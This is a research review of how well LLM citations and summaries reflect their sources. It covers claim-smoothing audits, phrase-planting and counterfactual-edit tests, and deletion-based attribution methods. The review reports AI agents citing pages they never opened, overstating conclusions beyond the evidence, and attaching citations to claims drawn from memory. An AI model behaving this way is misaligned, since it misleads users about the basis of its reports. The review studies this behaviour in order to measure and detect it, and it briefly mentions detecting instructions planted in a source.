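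The automatic classification matched human labels on 38 of 50 sentences, so these shares are approximate. They still suggest that a missing or wrong citation is weak evidence that a claim came from outside the sources, at least for the two systems with stronger models. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in commercial systems. For GPT-5 with web search, about 41% of relevant statements had support somewhere in the listed sources, but the answers cited only 18% of the sources that could have supported a statement.

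A working citation doesn't show that the system read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the activity logs of two research agents. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the 496 pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2% of 1,458. For the other pages it cited, Luna relied almost entirely on excerpts in the search results, which had a median length of 585 characters.

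An agent that sees only an excerpt can miss qualifications elsewhere on the page. For each of seven systems, a language model judged at least 22% of the main conclusions to be materially stronger than the cited pages justified. The share reached 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with 62% of these judgments in a sample, so the true shares may be lower. Supplying the full pages and an instruction to match each claim to the strength of the evidence cut the share from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone made much less difference.

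### Correct citations and faithful citations

All of these audits compare a claim with the page it cites. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim, and argue that it should also be *faithful*. A citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

A citation is *post-rationalized* when a model attaches it to a claim that the model did not derive from the cited passage. If a model writes the year of the sixth jacket from memory and then cites J because J contains the same year, the citation is correct but not faithful. A post-rationalized citation can also be wrong. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that knows the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it mentions Berlin.

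An entailment checker can flag the citation of the nightlife document but not the citation of J, because J does support the sentence. The presence of a citation doesn't show where a claim came from either, since Abbas and colleagues found that models often cite what they remember.

The causal condition is hard to test directly, but experiments can test its consequences. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change the claim or make the model rely on other evidence, including its own memory. Adding irrelevant material to the prompt should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this second consequence.

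### Planting the model's words in another passage

The researchers used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer questions with citations. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a phrase the model had cited a source for, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again to see whether it now cited that passage for the phrase. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't show which penguin is the largest, so they took a new citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

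The citation moved in 12% of cases when the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage, 57% when it was in a passage the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was in a passage the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The experiment had no comparison runs without the planted words, so it doesn't show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway.

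Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than Command R+. It answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets, and each question came with the same five passages in every run. They prompted it to put exactly one citation after each sentence, or to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer.

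Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters in each cited sentence and appended them to a passage the sentence did not cite. They ran the model again, found the new sentence most similar to the original, and checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

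### What the control changes

The *attributable rate* is the part of the result that the planted words account for:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

When the altered passage is one the model retrieved but did not cite, the second term must be zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt. Because the model always chose its most probable token, it then produces its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate.

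The results are different when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. The table gives the base model's results for both cases. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Uncited passage: words planted | Uncited passage: control | Passage cited elsewhere: words planted | Passage cited elsewhere: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 0% | 84.1% | 100% |
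| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | 89.6% | 100% |

The rates of 79% to 90% result from how the passages were chosen, so they are not evidence of post-rationalization. For these figures, Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer. Suppose a summary cites J for the sentence about the sixth jacket and V for a sentence about Villegas. If someone plants words about the jacket in V, the new summary will probably still cite V, because it still mentions Villegas. The control shows that all of these answers cited the passage before anyone altered it. Subtracting the control rate gives negative attributable rates, between −10 and −21 percentage points, because some answers no longer cited the passage after the change.

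Khan and Bhuyan got a more sensible result for the same passages with a stricter count, which included only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words. The attributable rates were then between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

The control doesn't explain why Command R+ moved its citations so much more often than Qwen. Even for uncited passages, where the control rate is zero, Qwen's rate on NQ was 14.0%, while Command R+'s was 57% on questions from the same collection. The models, the length of the planted phrases and the counting rules all differed, so it is unclear which caused the gap. The low rate on RAGTruth is another reason not to treat these numbers as fixed properties of the models.

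### Does rewarding correct answers improve citations?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. Other teams had used it to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that search for information before answering a question. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents the same passages as the base model and repeated the test with uncited passages.

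| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training brought no detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes slightly better than the base model and sometimes slightly worse, and chance could explain all of the differences. R-Search was worse on every dataset, though only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The lack of improvement makes sense, because the training rewards a correct answer even when the agent cites the wrong passage.

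A modest improvement is still possible. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. On NQ, a drop that large would halve the base model's rate, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. On RAGTruth, the base rate is only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible, but the estimates are more precise and allow for an improvement of less than one point.

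The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but in this test they had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates cover somewhat different sets of questions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because there was no version of the model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning.

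### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia datasets. This conclusion is stronger than their test justifies, because planting words in a passage changes what it supports. Once the cartoon summary ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", it contains part of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they did not check the moved citations by hand. Four added words can supply most of the support for a short claim. For example, adding "Nicklaus won in 1986" to passage V would make V a reasonable citation for a sentence about that win.

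The cartoon supports part of the claim, but the passage about Ledger supports all of it, so a careful writer with only one citation to give would choose the Ledger passage. The move shows that a few matching words can outweigh better evidence when the model chooses a citation.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't show where the model got the claim. Suppose the model reads the answer in the passage about Ledger on both runs, then chooses a citation by looking for similar words. On the first run, it cites the passage about Ledger. That citation is faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the passage both supports the claim and helped to cause it. On the second run, the planted words lead it to cite the cartoon, which did not supply the answer, so only the second citation is unfaithful.

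*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that one model chose its citations by shallow rules, in a process that ran in parallel with writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this assumption would require looking inside the model.

A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. If a model produces the date of the sixth jacket from memory, it may cite J because J is the closest match to its sentence, and J may well remain the closest match after someone adds four words to V. The share of post-rationalized citations could therefore be higher or lower than the share that moved.

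Changing the test could narrow down what attracts the citation. Khan and Bhuyan always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so the position may matter as well as the wording. When they planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question, the attributable rates were lower for all four datasets, at 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1%, which suggests that the passage's topic has some influence too. Planting four words from a different answer would show whether any addition draws citations or only matching words do. But none of these changes would show whether the model used the passage about Ledger. To test that, someone has to alter that passage and see whether the answer changes.

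### What a good citation score certifies

High citation recall means that a reader can usually confirm a sentence by reading the passages it cites. If recall is 90%, the reader should be able to confirm about nine sentences in ten, allowing for the checker's errors. The reader must also see the same text as the checker, which is easy to arrange for a contract but harder for a web page that may change. High precision means that the reader will open few irrelevant passages.

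If every citation in a summary sentence leads to a permitted source, and the cited passages together entail the sentence, then the sentence makes no claim that goes beyond those sources. A checker can get this wrong by filling gaps in the passages from its own knowledge.

Neither score proves that the model took the claim from the cited passage. To find unsupported claims, the law firm could run a checker on every citation, then have a lawyer read the sentences that fail and a random sample of those that pass. Some of the sentences that fail will only need a better citation.

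## Does the summary change when facts in the sources are changed?

A tester can check directly whether a model took a claim from a passage by changing the passage. Suppose a summary of the golf passage gives 1986 as the year of Nicklaus's sixth green jacket. The tester changes 1986 to 1984 everywhere in the passage and gives the edited version to the same model with the same request. If the new summary gives 1984, the model followed the passage. If it still gives 1986, the model supplied the year from stored knowledge, because the passage no longer contains it. If it gives another year or none, the test is inconclusive.

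A *counterfactual edit* changes a fact in a source, whereas planting a summary's words in another passage shows what attracts a citation. Repeating the edit over many facts also measures how often a summary would stay the same if the document were different, which determines how far a reader can trust the summary without checking it.

### From question answering to summaries

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such edits automatically. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

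$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of edited questions on which the model gave the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gave the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that matched neither, which were common.

Larger models relied on memory more. On questions from their own training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. But much of this was memory of the training questions. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on those questions and only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. Training with several passages per question also seems to help. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained that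 way.

A low ratio doesn't always mean that the model favored the passage over its memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have learned the original answer.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, applied a variant of the method to summarization. In the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, they replaced each person's name with a name from another country but left the stated nationality unchanged. One edited paragraph described Naoki Tsukahara as a former athlete from France. The summarization model BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo. The nationality in the summary should not have changed, so any change to match the new name was an error. The table shows how often that happened, with 400 edited paragraphs for each pair of countries.

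| Origin of the inserted name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors largely because it copied more, about eight tokens at a time compared with BART's two. Since the inserted names belonged to people with Wikipedia pages, BART might have been using stored facts about them. Ladhak and colleagues therefore tried names from outside Wikipedia and found a similar pattern, with error rates of 26% for Chinese names, 32% for Vietnamese, 4% for German and 2% for French. BART had apparently learned to associate kinds of names with countries, and it showed the same pattern in *AdvSumm* (2025). An edit can therefore reveal learned associations as well as stored facts, as Rickman's gender swaps did for care records.

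Summarizers also remembered particular events. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) changed the names of people in news articles, and the models sometimes wrote the original name anyway. All these summarizers are far weaker than current models, so their error rates are out of date, but the experimental designs still work.

### How often models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied the method to answers with citations. They gave six open models factual questions that call for a long answer, along with five retrieved passages and an instruction to cite them. After the model answered, a program looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. Then it replaced the number with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. Each model received 800 questions, and 542 to 613 of them, depending on the model, produced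 an answer with a suitable number.

| Model | Claims decided | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

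The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Llama relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model nearest in size, so a model's training matters at least as much as its size.

The four larger models put citations on 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. In the edited run, all of those citations were wrong because every passage gave a different number, but with the original passages they would have looked correct.

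These rates are shares of decided claims. Between 19% and 24% of cases gave no usable result, and the rates are inaccurate if those cases differ from the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four, although the number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. On two other sets of questions, the same model's rates were 4.5% and 2.4%, but these are based on four and three remembered claims, respectively.

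The first version of the experiment produced higher rates because of a mistake. The program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would count as having remembered it. Abbas and colleagues found the problem when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the program's labels. They disagreed with the program on 18, and 15 of those disagreements were due to the unedited titles. Correcting the mistake lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. In the original results, the true number was still visible in a title or the question for between 31% and 95% of the claims labelled as remembered. Any test of this kind will overstate the use of memory if the old value remains anywhere in the prompt.

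### Plausible and implausible edits

How far the edit moved a date affected the result about as much as the choice of model did.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The main results use the middle distance. A model may reject a year that is off by two centuries simply because it is implausible, so Abbas and colleagues describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the shortest distance the closest approximation to a measure of origin, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates of origin for these two models than the headline figures.

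Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the edited fact. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It flagged the edited fact in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, while Qwen2.5-7B did so once. Even when the edit changed the year by five or less, Qwen2.5-14B flagged it 43 times.

Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the source, because they reported its number. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. When three people later labelled 120 of this model's answers, their majority label matched the program's 82.8% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. A summary that did this would be hard to classify, because a reader would probably welcome the warning, but a warning that states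 the year the model remembers adds a fact from outside the permitted sources.

Newer models also object mainly to crude errors. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that five models could reliably answer. A language model wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer to each question, and the five models had to use them in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict in nearly all responses to the least plausible documents, but in only about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more tasks than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim. Testing with crude edits therefore shows more about whether a model notices obvious errors than about how it reads ordinary documents.

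The instruction in the prompt matters even more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models by giving them one false sentence, such as one about who directed a film, and then asking a question about it. When told to answer based only on the document, the models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

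With no instruction either way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time. This fell to 85.1% when it had already answered from memory in the same conversation, with rates of 95% for obscure facts and 72% for famous ones.

When Claude had not answered beforehand, memory could explain at most 0.9% of its answers, a lower rate than Abbas and colleagues found for any of their models. But the task was easier because the document was a single sentence that directly answered the question. The paper also suggests that earlier studies disagreed because some swapped one name in a passage while others wrote a new false passage. After a swap, the rest of the passage still describes the original, as when a passage about the war in Europe mentions Taiwan. A newly written passage has no such clues. This explanation comes from comparing other teams' results, and the paper's own experiments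 did not test it.

### Why the entailment checkers failed

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether entailment checkers could pick out the remembered claims. Four checkers scored the output of all six models, and the 24 AUROCs ranged from 0.415 to 0.650, with an average of 0.532, close to chance. They attribute this to the task rather than the checkers, arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

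That argument is sound for ordinary sources. If the golf passage and the summary both give 1986, the checker's input is the same whether the model took the year from the passage or from its training data, so even a perfect checker could not distinguish the two cases.

In the experiment, however, the checkers read the edited passages, which contradicted the remembered claims. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 when its passages gave 1866. None of the passages that this model cited for its 35 remembered claims contained the number it gave, while 96.5% of the passages it cited for other claims did. A good checker should have separated the two groups easily. Instead, the remembered claims had a slightly higher average entailment score, 0.329 against 0.214. A score of 0.214 is very low for claims when nearly all the cited passages contained their numbers. Some of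 those claims may have included other details that the passages lacked, but the checkers evidently performed poorly on this material.

Other research suggests that small checkers are weak at this task. In tests for *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), models had the most difficulty with errors that replaced one name or phrase, or swapped a word for its opposite. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared how metrics respond to real corrections and to harmless rewording, and only a prompted version of ChatGPT consistently distinguished the two. A current language model would probably catch many of the contradictions that these four checkers missed, but only because the edit had created them.

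### Documents the model can't have memorized

Instead of editing sources, a tester can use documents about things that don't exist. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had people write 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University". Each document comes with five questions, and about a fifth of all the questions have no answer in the document. Apart from lucky guesses, a model that answers the other questions correctly must have found the answers in the documents.

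All 18 models in the study did worse on these invented documents than on TriviaQA, an older set of questions with Wikipedia articles. Command R+'s recall was half as high as on TriviaQA. The invented documents may be harder in other ways, but memory clearly helped with TriviaQA, because the models tested without its articles did about as well as they had with them. A high score on familiar documents is therefore weak evidence that a model used the text it was given. Monteiro and colleagues released their collection in five parts, the last scheduled for June 2025, to delay its use in training. Newer models may have trained on all of it, so a tester today would do better to write new documents.

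Invented documents test whether a model can use a source when it has no prior knowledge of the subject, but not whether it will follow a source that contradicts a familiar fact. A model might summarize an imaginary battle accurately and still report a 30-day notice period in a contract that specifies 45 days, because 30 is more common.

An article about events after a model's training ended can contradict what the model learned, without anyone editing the article. For *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) collected BBC and CNN articles about politicians whose positions had changed. In 2021 CNN reported that President Joe Biden had signed executive orders on vaccines. PEGASUS, a model whose training data ended before then, wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" in its summary of the article.

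Annotators separated outdated errors like this one from other unsupported additions. On new BBC articles, the rate of outdated errors was 39.8% for PEGASUS and 33.3% for a model trained only on example summaries. The second model must have learned its old facts from those examples. On CNN articles, both rates were below 5%, probably because CNN's example summaries contain more text copied from the articles, which teaches models to copy too.

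Real articles are internally consistent, so they lack the clues that a swapped name can leave. But an article conflicts with the model's training only if the model learned the old fact and not the new one. The tester has to know when the model's training ended and keep finding new articles as models are updated. For private documents such as contracts, there may be no suitable events.

### When the source agrees with the model's memory

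Edited facts and new events both make a source disagree with what the model already knows, but most sources agree with it. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CoPE for cases where they agree. CoPE splits a response into single-fact sentences and uses an entailment model to score each one against the source. Sentences that score above 0.7 count as "contextual knowledge" and the rest as "parametric knowledge". When models were asked to write about a topic using a supplied text, about 70% to 75% of the sentences from most models counted as contextual knowledge, compared with about 55% for two reasoning models.

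CoPE's labels, "contextual" and "parametric", show whether the passage supports a claim, not where the model got it. If the model recalls 1986 from memory and the passage also gives 1986, the date counts as contextual. The mistaken claim that Villegas tied the record counts as parametric, even though the model probably got it by misreading the passage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they classify claims without assuming anything about how a model stores knowledge. The prompt didn't forbid outside facts, so the remaining 25% to 30% doesn't measure how often the model disobeyed.

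Combining CoPE with edits gives a rough indication of where a summary's sentences came from. When Tao and colleagues swapped names throughout the source texts for 20 topics, the contextual share fell for every model, by 2.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Some of the sentences that had matched the original texts presumably came from memory and stopped matching when the texts changed. But the share may also have fallen because the models hedged or avoided statements that conflicted with their training data.

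The measure can also locate unsupported sentences. These were more common towards the end of a response, so a reader with little time might check the last part first. In summaries of meetings, the share of supported sentences rose from 83% to 91% when the prompt told the model to use only the supplied text and to draw evenly on all of it.

### A test for summaries

Most of this evidence comes from short answers, and Abbas and colleagues edited only numbers. A test for summaries should include other kinds of fact and allow for summaries that leave the edited fact out. The golf passage could support these edits:

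| Original fact | Edited fact | Sign that the model used memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986 | He won it in 1984 | The summary says 1986 |
| In 1963 he was younger than any previous winner | He was younger than all but one previous winner | The summary calls him the youngest winner up to then |
| Villegas made two holes-in-one | Another professional made them | The summary names Villegas |
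| The day's five holes-in-one equalled the record | The day's four fell one short of the record | The summary says that the record was equalled |

The tester first asks the model about the subject without providing the document, to find out which facts it can already supply. Changing a fact the model can't supply tests whether it reads the document correctly, but not whether it replaces the document's facts with ones from its training. In a contract, the tester can replace terms the model would predict with unusual but possible ones.

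*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) sets three conditions for a valid edit. It must change the fact and not just the wording, the new value must be the same kind of thing in the same form, and the sentence must remain grammatical and plausible. Anything that depends on the fact must change too, including in titles, captions, file names and the request itself. For example, if the sixth jacket's date is changed to 1984, a mention of the 23 years since the first jacket must become 21 years. The new value should not already appear elsewhere in the document, which rules out 1963 and 2002.

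A person should read the edited version before anyone uses it. When Longpre and colleagues checked passages with automatic swaps, only 84% read naturally, compared with 98% of the originals. Dates and numbers are the easiest facts to edit, but a test that changes only those would be narrow. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, filters out changed dates and numbers as trivial.

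The model should then summarize each version in a new conversation, since an earlier answer makes it less likely to follow the source. The edit must also be made before the model writes. Afendulev and colleagues changed the document after four models had answered, then asked where the answer had come from, and the models' reports never changed. Because a model can word a summary differently each time, the tester should run each version several times, including the original. A version that states the same fact in other words is another useful control. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, at least 15% of the model's answers matched neither name, so rewording alone can change the output.

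A summary that omits the edited fact gives no verdict. If the model's developer provides token probabilities, there is a way around this, which is to keep the original summary $S$ and calculate how much less probable it becomes when the edited source $X'$ replaces the original source $X$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p(S \mid X) - \log p(S \mid X')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the summary. A large $\Delta$ means the summary's probability depended on the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues developed this measure to find omissions, since changing a fact should hardly affect the probability of a summary that leaves it out. With up to three edits per fact, the measure separated summaries that omitted a fact from those that included it with AUROCs of 0.764 to 0.825. When they paired the edits with the wrong facts, the AUROC for a single edit fell almost to chance.

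However, rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changed the score. With that effect subtracted, the AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. The measure depends partly on wording, so it is better as a supplement to new summaries than as a replacement for them.

Someone should read the new summaries, or have a language model compare them with both versions of the fact. Simple text matching makes mistakes, as when the program used by Abbas and colleagues found "1982" inside "1982-83". The results might look like this for 200 edits, each in a different document:

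| Result | Number of summaries |
|---|---|
| Gives only the new fact | 170 |
| Gives the old fact | 6 |
| Gives the new fact but objects, stating the old one | 4 |
| Leaves the fact out | 20 |

Of the 180 summaries that mention the fact, 6 (3.3%) kept the old version, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 7.1%. A strict rule would also count the four objections as use of outside knowledge, which raises the rate to 5.6%. It is best to report both rates and the omissions, because a model that leaves out surprising facts could otherwise score well.

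### What a pass certifies

Passing this test shows that the summary followed the source for these facts under these edits. If summaries give the new value for all of 300 edits, each in a separate document, the model would probably keep the old value for less than about 1% of similar facts. This estimate assumes that the model, instruction and kind of document stay the same, and that the edits are about as noticeable as the differences that matter in practice. A model that follows a changed year may still miss a dropped "not" or an unusual exception in a contract.

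The test covers only facts that the source contains. A summary could reflect every edit and still add that Nicklaus was born in Columbus, which the test would miss because the passage has no birthplace to change. Finding such additions requires a support check.

A pass also doesn't prove that the model took the year from the passage the first time. It may write 1986 from memory when the passage agrees and follow the passage when it gives a different year. Of the claims that Abbas and colleagues examined, there were 220 for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the answer without any passages, and it still followed the edited passages for 191 of those. The passages could therefore override its memory in those 191 cases, but the original answers may have come from memory, the passages, or both. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the summary would have reported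 a different year if the passage had.

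## Can deleting parts of the source show what the model used?

Deletion is easier to automate than a counterfactual edit, which needs a plausible false fact that someone has to invent and check. A program removes a passage from the source and measures how much less probable the model's original sentence becomes. Researchers call this *context attribution*, which means scoring each part of the input by how much it raises the probability of the output.

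The program gives the model the altered source with the original summary, unchanged, and records the probability of each summary token. This takes a single run because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text at once. The method requires access to those probabilities, which, as Abbas and colleagues note, the leading closed models don't expose.

### One passage at a time

The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. Let $C$ be the source, $Q$ the request and $R$ the sentence under test, given the summary so far. The score of passage $s_i$ is the fall in log-probability when the passage is removed:

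$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "1986" from 0.96 to 0.02, the passage scores 3.87 for that word (with natural logarithms). If the probability only falls to 0.95, the passage scores 0.01.

A source with $n$ passages needs $n + 1$ runs, so scoring each sentence of a 100-sentence report takes 101. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation partly by reusing the work already done on text before the deleted passage. In theory this nearly halves the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster. It also deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. For a report of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs takes 32 runs, and 21 of those use only a fifth of the text.

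The third way to speed up scoring is to use a smaller model from the same family. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with scores from the 70-billion-parameter model. Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster. But a smaller model is risky for checking whether a summary relied on the model's memory, because it has probably stored fewer facts than the model that wrote the summary and may depend on a passage that the larger model didn't need.

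### Many random deletions

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes many sentences at once. Each run keeps or drops every sentence at random, with equal chances, and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original statement. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The method then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

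The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, also penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

That penalty suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the number of runs needed then grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a source of 98 sentences. The same runs can be reused for every statement in a summary, so attributing a second statement takes almost no extra computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) analyzes how many runs guarantee a good approximation to every leave-one-out score.

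### Other comparisons

ARC-JSD, the method of Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also removes one sentence at a time, but it looks beyond the word the model wrote. At each position it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, with and without the sentence. If $P$ and $P'$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

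$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 when nothing changes and at most $\log 2$. The sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all positions.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to improve citations. If a model cites the sentences $E$ for a statement $r$, the citation earns the reward

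$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

A citation's reward is high when the model gives the statement a high probability with only the cited sentences left in the source, and a low probability with those sentences deleted. The program samples up to ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also train the model to prefer high-reward citations, after which the program no longer needs to delete text.

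The cheapest comparison removes the whole source. For each token $r_t$ it calculates

$$\log p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_{<t}) - \log p(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the summary up to that point. A user can average this contrast over a sentence or look at a single word, such as a date.

| Method | What it removes | Runs for a 100-sentence source |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Each sentence in turn | 101 |
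| AttriBoT | Paragraphs, then sentences | About 32 in the example above, many on shorter text or a smaller model |
| ContextCite | Random halves of the source | 32 to 256 |
| ARC-JSD | Each sentence in turn | 101 |
| SelfCite reward | The cited sentences, then everything else | 2 for each candidate citation |
| With and without the source | Everything | 2 |

### How well they do their own job

These methods are designed to find the parts of a source that affect the output, and they do it well. One test measures how well a method's scores rank the effects of new random deletions, where 1 is a perfect ranking. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* measured 0.94 for ContextCite and 0.85 for AttriBoT on Llama 3 8B's summaries of news articles. The test somewhat favours ContextCite because it resembles the way ContextCite fits its weights.

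ContextCite is also good at finding malicious instructions hidden in a source. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. ARC-JSD picks out the sentence that human annotators marked as the evidence for an answer. Li, Chen and colleagues report that it is about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods, including ContextCite, and up to three times as fast.

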